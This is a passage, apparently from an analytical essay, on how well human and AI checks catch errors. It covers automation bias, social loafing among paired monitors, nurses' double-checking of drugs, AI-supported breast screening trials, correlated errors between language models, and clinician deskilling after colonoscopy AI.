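This seems to have happened in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, in which five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The AI gave every severe case a high probability, though it also highlighted some moderate ones. The cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6 percent of severe cases without the AI and only slightly fewer with it. They read the scans faster and more consistently with the AI, but most of their errors were in one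 hard-to-recognise form of the disease, and these persisted even when the AI indicated the right diagnosis.

Overseers can therefore follow a tool too rarely as well as too often. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue for *trust calibration*, which means matching how closely people check each recommendation to how accurate it is. This is a good aim, but the heart-sound participants would have needed to know which recommendations were wrong, and they had trouble recognizing them.

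The requirement can also be too strict, because a less accurate check, like the payment company's specialist reviewer, can still be worth having. But such a tool helps only if people keep checking as carefully as before. The students in Skitka's study didn't, so an organisation would have to test whether its staff do before relying on the tool.

It is often better to divide the work so that nobody has to watch a machine that is nearly always right. The payment company could let its system issue small refunds alone, since mistakes there cost little, and have a person decide the large ones without seeing a recommendation they might defer to. That person would be making decisions all day. Somebody would still have to check a sample of the small refunds.

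## What a second human check adds

An organisation that doubts whether one person can oversee a machine may add a second person. The second person helps less if each tries less hard because the other is checking, or if the same information misleads them both. Psychologists have tested for both problems in the laboratory. Much of the evidence from real workplaces comes from hospitals, where two nurses often check a drug before a patient gets it.

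### Checking a machine with a partner

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant. They supervised an automated system that diagnosed one reaction chamber after another, while ordering chemicals and changing coolant. To check a diagnosis, they had to click on two raw readings. Some participants worked alone. The researchers told the others that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses, and that only the pair's combined result would count.

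Over 48 minutes, people working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Psychologists call this *social loafing*, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Sagan feared the same kind of shirking among guards. The gap widened during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more over time and people with a partner checked slightly less.

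Together, the two members of a pair checked 125 diagnoses, compared with 112 for one person working alone. Cymek and colleagues emphasise that this difference was not significant, but with so few participants that is weak evidence that the partner added nothing. Pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked, and people working alone left 32. Two people who each worked as hard as the solo participants, and skipped diagnoses independently of each other, would have left about 7. Loafing therefore seems to have removed about half of the benefit that a second person could have added.

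The automated system in that experiment never failed, so nobody had an error to catch. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, ran two similar experiments in which the system did fail. People working in pairs who expected only a team evaluation checked less than people working alone and found 25 percent fewer failures, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. Those who expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their combined results were better than one person's.

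Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found that people with a partner missed more unexpected failures than people working alone, and that expecting individual feedback reduced this effect. These participants expected feedback only once, at the end of a short session, and the benefit may wear off over months of routine work. To give such feedback, an employer also has to find out what each person missed.

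Two people can catch more failures than one even if each catches 25 percent fewer when working with a partner. Someone who catches 80 percent of failures alone would catch 60 percent with a partner, and two such people would together catch 84 percent if their misses were independent. But someone who catches 95 percent alone would drop to about 71 percent, and the pair would catch only 92 percent. Under these assumptions, a pair does better than one person only if that person would catch less than about 89 percent alone. Loafing therefore does the most damage where one careful person would have caught nearly everything, and a second person helps more on harder tasks.

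### Crews misled by the same aid

Two people can also miss an error together even when neither is slacking. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues tested whether two-person crews resist automation bias better than individuals. As Cymek and colleagues describe the results, crews and individuals did not differ in how often they missed events that the aid failed to flag or followed its wrong instructions. A year later, Mosier and colleagues found no obvious benefit from crews.

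In the earlier experiment by Skitka's group, students working alone followed about 65 percent of the aid's wrong instructions. If two students had erred independently, and either could have stopped the mistake, the pair would have followed a little over 40 percent. A crew that does no better than one person gets none of that benefit, either because its members relied on each other or because the same instruction misled them both.

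The crew experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers didn't measure how carefully each person monitored the instruments. Individual feedback should help if people are relying on each other, but it may do little if both are reading the same wrong instruction. In that case, giving the second person information that doesn't come from the aid would probably help more.

### Seeing the first person's answer

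The second person often works after the first and can see what the first decided. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether seeing that decision makes a difference. Participants searched 320 grainy pictures, made to resemble breast X-rays, for a hidden letter E. Only a tenth of the pictures contained one. They had to move a small window over a picture to sharpen it, so the software could record how much they searched and for how long.

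In one experiment with 60 participants, the second inspector didn't see the first one's marks. Both inspectors searched for about as long, and over as much of each picture, as people working alone. A person working alone found 40 percent of the targets and a pair found 71 percent, slightly more than the 64 percent expected if two such people searched independently. False alarms also rose, from 1.6 to 3.0 over the 320 pictures.

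In another experiment, 57 participants did the same task, but the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from a partner and that Cymek had placed herself. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the pictures and then stopped, as if the partner had become tired. Second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each picture than first inspectors, and raised far fewer false alarms than people working alone. After the marks stopped, second inspectors found 34 percent of the targets, compared with 36 percent for people working alone and 44 percent for first inspectors. With groups this small, the differences could easily be due to chance.

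Combining the first and second inspectors' results for those last pictures gives 67 percent, which suggests that showing the marks did little harm. However, the second inspectors never saw the first inspectors' real marks. Someone who sees a partner's real marks, which miss about half the targets throughout, might search harder to compensate or might just confirm the marks.

Other studies that Cymek reviews give more reason to hide the first checker's answer from the second. In an experiment on chemical quality control, second inspectors who also had other tasks checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's ratings, but not when they couldn't. In a study of proofreading, people who followed a highly reliable reader spent less time on the document and missed more errors, while those who followed a less reliable reader didn't. A good first check may weaken the second one, though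 pairs in the quality-control experiments still found more defects than one person.

The pairs in the picture search also spent almost twice as long on each picture as one person did, 15 seconds instead of 8. Some of their advantage may come from the extra time rather than the second person. To find out, researchers would have to ask one person to search every picture twice. A second search by the same person would catch targets missed through lapses of attention, but probably not targets the person had looked at and misread.

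### Two nurses and one dose

*Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, the plan for a British study (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England, more than half of them made while giving the drug, although most do no harm. In an *independent double-check*, two nurses separately verify details such as the patient, drug and dose, and neither tells the other what to expect. In a *primed double-check*, one nurse tells the other the answer, for example by holding up a syringe and saying that it contains five milligrams of morphine. The other nurse may then look only for confirmation.

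For decades hospitals required double-checks with little evidence that they worked. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2019) found 13 relevant studies and rated only three as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant difference, and one recorded only whether nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

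Poor measurement made some of the larger studies unreliable. In a trial of insulin injections, nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records for the errors of nurses who checked alone. People rarely report all their mistakes, so the comparison favoured double-checking. An Australian trial covering about 129,000 doses found 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 3.0 with one. But it relied partly on voluntary reports, which miss most errors, and error rates fell on every ward during the trial, whether one or two nurses checked.

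Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors, so that they know how many there were. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) did this with a simulated patient and found that double-checking caught more errors but still missed many. Of 21 pairs of nurses told to double-check, 7 noticed a wrong dose, compared with 2 of the 22 in the single-check group. Every pair noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54 percent of the single-check group.

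But the double-checking nurses were giving insulin and the others a sedative, so the difference may partly reflect how carefully nurses treat insulin. Two independent nurses who each caught the wrong dose 9 percent of the time would together catch it about 17 percent of the time, while these pairs caught it 33 percent of the time. With so few pairs, chance could also explain much of the gap. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had raised a concern, or hurried them along.

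### The 2026 trial

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in pairs through 41 two-hour sessions, and every pair did both single checks and independent double-checks, in random order, on sets of medications containing planted errors. Across 1,160 doses, they had 640 chances to detect an error and detected 72.2 percent.

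Independent double-checks caught 77.7 percent of the errors and single checks 66.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, double-checking caught 11 percent more errors than single-checking, with a 95 percent range of 1 to 21 percent. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medications. The last column of the table shows what a pair would catch if each nurse caught as many errors as a nurse checking alone and their misses were independent.

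| Nurses | One nurse | Independent double-check | Expected from two independent nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Experienced nurses came close to the result expected if the two checks were independent, but pairs overall missed 22.3 percent of errors. If the first nurse in each pair missed 33.7 percent, as nurses did alone, then the second missed about two-thirds of what the first had missed. Swain and Guttmann's formulas give roughly that rate for high dependence, even though these nurses had instructions to check separately.

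Among the less experienced nurses, pairs caught fewer errors than one nurse did alone. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, shared blind spots can't explain it, because a second nurse who misses the same errors as the first leaves the total caught unchanged. At least one nurse in the pair must have performed worse than they would have alone. Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues found direct signs of this in the less experienced nurses, who caught 26 percent more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair.

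Separate information was therefore not enough for these nurses. They may have counted on the second nurse to catch what they missed, or felt less responsible for the result. The experienced nurses gained far more from double-checking, but they also had more room to improve, since they caught fewer errors alone. It is unclear why they caught fewer, but a hospital shouldn't assume that experience makes a nurse better at checking alone.

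The trial is the best evidence so far on whether two separate checks catch more drug errors than one. But it was a simulation with about one error for every two doses, and the nurses knew researchers were studying them. On a ward, a nurse may check many doses in a row without finding anything serious, which could make both kinds of check less careful.

### What nurses do on the ward

Hospitals may also get few independent checks even when their rules require them. Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1 percent), a primed check for 92.5 percent, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

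*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a research review, points out that a completed record doesn't show that anyone checked independently. A hospital that looked only at signatures would have concluded that nearly everyone was following the double-checking rule. The review lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free second nurse among the main obstacles, so reminding nurses of the rule may achieve little unless they are given time to follow it.

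Primed checks showed no clear benefit. Where the rules required a double-check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with one and 71 per 100 without. Most of these errors were minor or could not have done harm. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and wards, Westbrook, Li and colleagues estimated that double-checking lowered the odds of an error by 11 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 35 percent reduction to a 21 percent increase, so a modest benefit is still possible.

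Comparing double-checked doses with single-checked ones can easily mislead, because nurses don't choose which doses to double-check at random. Across all 5,140 doses, those checked by two nurses had about 67 errors per 100, and those checked by one had about 42. Double-checking seems harmful here only because the hospital required it for the riskier drugs. The apparent harm disappeared once the researchers separated required checks from optional ones.

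Separating them doesn't remove every difference. Only 231 of the doses that required a double-check went without a full one. The comparison understates the benefit of double-checking if nurses skipped it mainly for simple doses, and overstates it if they skipped it when they were rushed.

The same difficulty affects the study's most encouraging result. When a double-check was optional and nurses chose to do one, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower, even though almost all of these checks were also primed. Perhaps nurses ask for help when they are unsure, and a colleague who hears a specific doubt pays more attention than one doing a routine check. But nurses also double-checked more often when they weren't multitasking, so the calmer conditions may have prevented the errors.

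### Which doses are worth a second nurse

Each double-check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Fylan and colleagues put the total for this 340-bed hospital at about 133 hours a day, or about 17 eight-hour shifts. They also cite error rates of about 5.6 percent for drugs given by mouth and 35 percent for drugs given into a vein. If an independent second check catches an extra 11.4 percent of errors, as in the 2026 simulation, it would take about 17 hours of nursing time to catch each additional error in drugs given by mouth, and about 3 hours for drugs given into a vein.

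These figures are rough because they combine a simulation with studies of different wards and count trivial and fatal errors equally. They still suggest that hospitals should reserve double-checks for drugs where errors are likely or dangerous. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, took a similar position in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. Responding to the 2019 review, the institute agreed that good studies were scarce but still favoured using independent checks judiciously.

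The nursing researcher Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, goes further and wants hospitals to stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. Her best argument is that the requirement is impractical. The nurses in her trial overwhelmingly said independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward, and looking for a second nurse can delay pain relief or antibiotics.

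But she overstates the trial's evidence when she writes that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. That figure appears to describe the first nurse in each pair, not the pair as a whole. Pairs caught more errors than single nurses did.

Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, deaths and length of stay didn't increase. This is reassuring about large harms, but deaths in intensive care have many causes, so a few extra fatal errors might not show in the total. If the unit learned of errors from staff reports, removing the second nurse also removed someone who might have noticed and reported them.

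Fylan and colleagues plan to study six hospital services in England as they make single checks the default. Nurses can still ask a colleague about one difficult step, such as a complex calculation, without repeating the whole check together. Observers will record doses before and after the change. The study has no comparison group and mainly tests whether the change is practical, so a later randomised trial would have to measure its effect on errors. That trial may also need to measure outcomes other than errors, because hospitals use double-checks partly to deter staff from stealing opioids and other controlled drugs.

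## Replacing a human check with a machine

Breast screening also depends on double-checks. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), and doubtful cases usually go to a meeting to decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. Programmes would like AI to take over some of the reading because radiologists are scarce in many countries and only about 6 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. Several large studies have tested this, which makes screening the best-studied case of a machine doing the work of a human checker.

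A programme can add AI to its two radiologists or use it to replace one of them. Adding it reduces missed cancers as long as the radiologists read as carefully as before. Replacing a radiologist also loses whatever that radiologist would have caught that the AI misses.

### Three ways to use AI

The simplest substitution uses AI as the second reader. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested this on about 55,000 women. According to the review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. An earlier simulation, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, combined AI results with radiologists' past decisions. On one manufacturer's machines, replacing a reader with AI lowered the share of cancers found from 88.8 to 87.5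 percent and the share of women called back from 9.2 to 7.8 percent.

ScreenTrustCAD compared the two methods on the same scans, so two radiologists still read each one without seeing the AI's results. This makes the comparison precise, but it can't show whether a radiologist reads differently when AI replaces the second radiologist.

The same study also tested AI as an addition to the two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI could send a scan to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had picked it out. The radiologists and the AI together did better than the two radiologists alone.

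AI can also determine how many radiologists read each scan. A large Swedish trial used AI this way, while a German study added AI to the usual two readers.

### The Swedish trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their scans read with AI support or by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the others. The radiologists could see the score from the start, and after reading a scan they turned on marks showing what the software had flagged as suspicious.

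AI-supported reading found 338 cancers and standard reading found 262, an increase of 29 percent. Radiologists recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the standard group, but almost all the extra recalls were of women with cancer. The AI group had only seven more false alarms, 772 compared with 765. It also needed 44 percent fewer readings, but the researchers did not measure reading time, so the saving in time may be different.

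The radiologists in the AI group often decided against recalling women whose scans the software had rated high-risk. If they had recalled every woman whose scan scored 10, they would have recalled 3,800 women. For the riskiest 1 percent or so of scans, they were told to recall everyone except in obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39 percent. The trial therefore provides evidence about radiologists working with AI, but little about AI working alone.

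In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, AI-supported reading found about 20 percent more cancers. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the increase later grew because radiologists got used to the software and perhaps came to trust it more, though more trust helps only while the software is right.

To find out what the screening had missed, researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other. That is 12 percent fewer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so AI-supported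 reading passed. It probably leads to at most about 3 more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

Some reports went further. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduces breast cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12 percent. AI may have this effect, but a difference of 11 cancers between groups of 53,000 women could easily be due to chance.

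Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, or would never have caused harm. Finding a cancer one screening earlier can matter a great deal, and most of the extra ones were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. But 23 were *in situ*, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some *in situ* cancers never spread.

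This also affects how to read the trial's sensitivity figures. Sensitivity here means the share of all known cancers that the screening found, which was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. It rises whenever screening finds another cancer, even one that would have stayed harmless.

Invasive lobular cancers went against the trend, with 31 found at screening in the AI group and 40 in the other group. These cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, and a small Spanish study had a similar result. The numbers are too small to show that the software tends to miss these cancers, but they are a reason to keep counting them separately.

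MASAI removed the second reader for about nine in ten scans and, at the same time, gave the remaining readers the AI's scores and marks. This combination did better than two unaided radiologists, so the AI more than made up for the loss of the second reader. To measure how much a second reader still adds when a clinic uses AI, a trial would have to compare one reader with AI against two readers with AI.

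### The German study

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, come closer to measuring the effect of adding AI to human checks. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, and two radiologists read every scan. Either radiologist could use viewing software from Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers.

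The software marked more than half of all scans as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5 percent it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these scans to be clear, an alert pointed to the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The alert came only after the radiologist had made a decision, so it couldn't influence the first reading.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them. This led to 541 recalls and the detection of 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be slightly too strong, since the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

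The table gives the main results of both studies. The German figures include a statistical adjustment.

| Per 1,000 women | Sweden, AI-supported | Sweden, two readers | Germany, two readers and AI | Germany, two readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | not yet known | not yet known |

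The German results depend heavily on that adjustment, because the radiologists chose which scans to read with AI. Some used Vara's software to read the scans it had marked as normal, then switched to other software with better image-comparison tools for the rest. Before the adjustment, the AI group had clearly more recalls, and 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 6.0 in the other group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the AI's rating of each scan and for which radiologists read it. This correction is reasonable, though a randomised trial wouldn't have needed it. They tested the method by looking for an effect where there should be none, and found almost none.

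Part of the increase came from in situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Without data on interval cancers, nobody can say how many of the extra findings helped the women.

Screening programmes are already using such software. *PRAIM*, an announcement by the company Vara, says that 40 percent of Germany's screening centres have Vara's AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's national programme, cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI, while recalls fell by about a fifth and the radiologists' workload fell by a third. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel took the latest Swedish results as confirming that AI-supported reading has a place in future screening.

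### Scans that the AI calls normal

A programme could save much more time if nobody read the scans that the AI marks as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that, in Germany, this would have left radiologists with 57 percent fewer scans to read. The programme would still have found 16.7 percent more cancers than two radiologists without AI, compared with 17.6 percent more when radiologists used AI but still read every scan. Recalls would have been 15 percent lower.

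In the AI group, radiologists found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans that the software had marked as normal. Reading such a scan took 39 seconds on average. If both radiologists took that long, they spent about 170 hours on these scans for each cancer they found. They recalled 1,905 women, with about 94 false alarms for every cancer. The other scans led to fewer than 5 false alarms for every cancer.

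These figures are strong evidence that human checking can do harm. A recall means worry and more tests, sometimes including a biopsy. A programme might reasonably decide that sparing 94 women this is worth finding one cancer later, though others might reasonably disagree.

The 20 cancers may understate what people can find, though. Radiologists without AI support found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans the software had rated normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI-supported group. Perhaps the "normal" label made radiologists in that group read less carefully. The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans with this label and 30 seconds for scans with no label, although normal scans are probably quicker to read anyway. Chance alone would produce a gap in detection rates this wide about one time in 20, and the radiologists chose which scans to read with AI, so the gap only hints at automation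 bias. At the higher rate, the AI-supported group would have found about 16 more cancers, still far fewer than the 204 that followed from the alerts.

### When the software fails everywhere

All these figures apply when the software is working. In MASAI, a software failure left 342 scans without an AI rating, and radiologists read them in the standard way. That was easy because the trial had enough radiologists for standard reading. A programme that had cut its staff to match the smaller workload would need about 80 percent more readings whenever the AI was down.

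Staff would at least know about such an outage. Suppose instead that an update makes the software mark an extra one in ten cancers as normal, in a country where nobody reads those scans any more. Vara says it processes more than 80,000 mammograms a month. If each is one woman's examination, about 500 of the women have a cancer that screening would normally find, and the faulty software would miss about 50 of those cancers every month. A centre that screens 2,000 women a month would find 11 cancers instead of 12, and its staff would see nothing unusual. To spot the drop within a few months, someone would have to be adding up the results from all the centres.

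Radiologists share blind spots too, but 119 of them are unlikely to get worse on the same day. MASAI can't show how often software gets worse all at once, because it tested one version of one program on one manufacturer's machines. For a fault that affects every scan, its 53,000 AI-supported screenings count as a single observation lasting 20 months. PRAIM is a little more informative because Vara changed its AI models three times during the study, but three changes without a serious failure don't rule out one after a later change.

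The trials also can't show how well radiologists would read after years of working with AI. In MASAI, each radiologist rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read, so all of them kept practising without AI about half the time. Fourteen of the sixteen had more than five years' experience. A radiologist who had always worked with AI might be less able to take over from it, and a study of colonoscopy suggests even experienced doctors can lose some of their skill.

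### Using one AI to check another

A second AI can check the first cheaply and without getting tired, and a company can buy it from a different supplier. But its value as a safeguard depends on its conditional miss rate, meaning how often it fails when the first AI has failed, and language models seem to make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If wrong answers were spread evenly across the three incorrect options of a four-option question, two wrong models would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

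Suppose the payment company has a second model answer each question and raises an alarm when the answers differ. If the second model is also wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, the check misses 30 percent of the first model's errors. The check is still useful, but it would miss only 17 percent if the errors were evenly spread and the models' mistakes had nothing in common.

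Two checks can also agree because somebody gave both the same wrong information. Rovai (2026) describes how this happened in his own work in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*. He wanted to count the objects that one public catalogue of satellites and other space objects listed as still in orbit and another listed as gone. To be safe, he had two programs do the count in different ways. One used Python to read the original files, and the other queried a database. Both counted 932 objects, but the right number was about 220.

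The mistake was in a list of status codes that both programs used. One catalogue gives each object a code for the event that ended a phase of its flight, such as a landing or a docking. The programs treated an object as gone if its code was on the list, and as still in orbit otherwise. For example, one catalogue ended its record of the Gemini 8 spacecraft when the spacecraft docked with another vehicle, and the other recorded its landing. Both were right, but the programs counted this as a disagreement.

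Nothing in the system raised an alarm, but Rovai went back over the data because the results "felt thin". He read the catalogue's documentation and corrected the count to 261, which was also wrong. He had assumed that an explosion or collision meant an object was gone, but in most of these cases the catalogue listed a surviving piece still in orbit. Three checks he had built after the first mistake didn't catch the second. He found it by going through the definitions line by line and looking up each object's later history in a file the programs had never used.

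Rovai also tested whether AI would have written a better second check. He showed three of Anthropic's Claude models the faulty code and asked for another way to do the count. Some requests asked for an independent method, and some forbade sharing any code with the original. Of the 75 programs the models wrote, 72 gave the same wrong answer, 932. Even when the request included the catalogue's definitions, 29 of 30 programs still gave 932. Only one of the 75 would have exposed the mistake, because it stopped and listed the codes nobody had classified.

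This was one task with models from one company, and Rovai asked them for a second count rather than a review of the first. They might have done better if told to look for mistakes. They also could not look up the file that settled the difficult cases. But the programs looked independent, with new names and comments that cited the documentation, so a reviewer could easily have trusted them. Anyone who wants two independent checks has to compare the information each relies on. If both rely on the same list, that list must be checked separately against the original source.

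### When adding a check helps

People and AI may have less in common than two AI models do. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that even a mediocre AI can therefore make people safer. He was responding to researchers who tested how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards and judged them unsafe to use because they got less than 70 percent right. Radpour objects that this assumes the AI would work alone. A person who is tired or used to a risk may overlook a hazard that an AI would mention.

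In his example, a person misses 20 percent of hazards, an AI misses 30 percent, and the two together miss 6 percent. Replacing the person with the AI would raise the share of missed hazards from 20 to 30 percent. Whether the AI is good enough therefore depends on whether it works alongside the person or replaces them.

Radpour gets 6 percent by multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes their errors are independent, and he has no measurements of his own to support it. But his argument doesn't require full independence. If the AI missed 60 percent of the hazards that the person missed, the two together would miss 12 percent, still well below the 20 percent the person misses alone. The alerts in the German study show the same benefit in practice, with a different kind of software.

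The benefit can disappear if the person relies on the AI too much. With independent errors, the person's own miss rate would have to rise from 20 to 67 percent before the pair did worse than the person had done alone. If the AI missed 60 percent of what the person missed, a rise to 33 percent would be enough. Changes of that size do occur. Skitka's students missed 3 percent of certain events without an aid, and 41 percent with an aid that failed to announce them. Radpour calls such shared errors the most dangerous kind. He expects them to be rare when the AI only gives advice, but Skitka's aid also only gave advice.

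Adding a person to a good machine can make the results worse too. Suppose the refund system gets one refund in 1,000 wrong, and its reviewers catch 80 percent of these mistakes but also wrongly reverse one correct refund in 500. Out of 100,000 refunds a day, they fix 80 mistakes and introduce about 200. They would reduce the total number of mistakes only if they reversed fewer than one correct refund in 1,250. When a machine does routine work very reliably, it may well be better for people not to change its results.

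But that conclusion is based on treating all mistakes as equal, when a refund that empties an account does far more harm than one that arrives late. It also depends on the machine staying as accurate as it is now. If a fault made one refund in ten wrong for a day, the same reviewers would correct 8,000 refunds and introduce errors into about 180. One such day every two months would offset the harm the reviewers did on all the other days, provided they could still catch 80 percent of the mistakes after two months with so few to find.

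## Loss of skill among the people who remain

Reviewers who catch 80 percent of a machine's mistakes today may catch far fewer after two years in which it made hardly any. Some may have lost the skill. Others may still have it but no longer look as closely, and people hired during those years may never have acquired it. These causes are hard to distinguish by counting missed errors.

### Colonoscopy after the introduction of AI

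In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics judge doctors partly by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how doctors who had got used to these marks performed without them.

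Four Polish clinics introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 that the same 19 doctors did without AI in the three months after. The doctors had about 28 years' experience on average. Their detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

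Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations nearly doubled. The patients examined without AI were slightly younger than before, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference. However, the clinics had no recorded reason for the examination for more than a third of patients, so no adjustment could fully account for changes in why people were examined.

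Detection was also surprisingly low when the AI was on. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about 20 percent. The same relative gain would have taken these doctors from 28.4 to about 34 percent, but they reached only 25.3 percent. A change in patients or a general decline in the doctors' skill or effort would lower the rates both with and without AI. If the doctors got worse, trials that compare examinations with and without AI may overstate its benefit. In these clinics, such a comparison would show a gain of about 3 points, although detection with AI was no better than before the clinics had AI.

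Nearly two-thirds of the drop came from five women who did about a quarter of the examinations. Their detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a difference that could be due to chance. It is hard to see why AI would affect women so much more. The five may have had an unusually good three months before the clinics introduced AI. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility about the two clinics with the highest initial rates, which also had the largest drops.

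Even if the doctors got worse, they may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for 28 years, and they were still doing nearly half of their diagnostic examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused, and feel less responsible. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test this.

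The review *Augmentation or erosion* found no other direct evidence that using AI weakens clinicians' unaided work. A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and counted those in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

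| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower at the end than at the start, with a 95 percent range from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31 percent. The Norwegian doctors therefore probably didn't have a decline that large, but they may have had a smaller one.

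The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill, although doctors could also regain lost skill by practising. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

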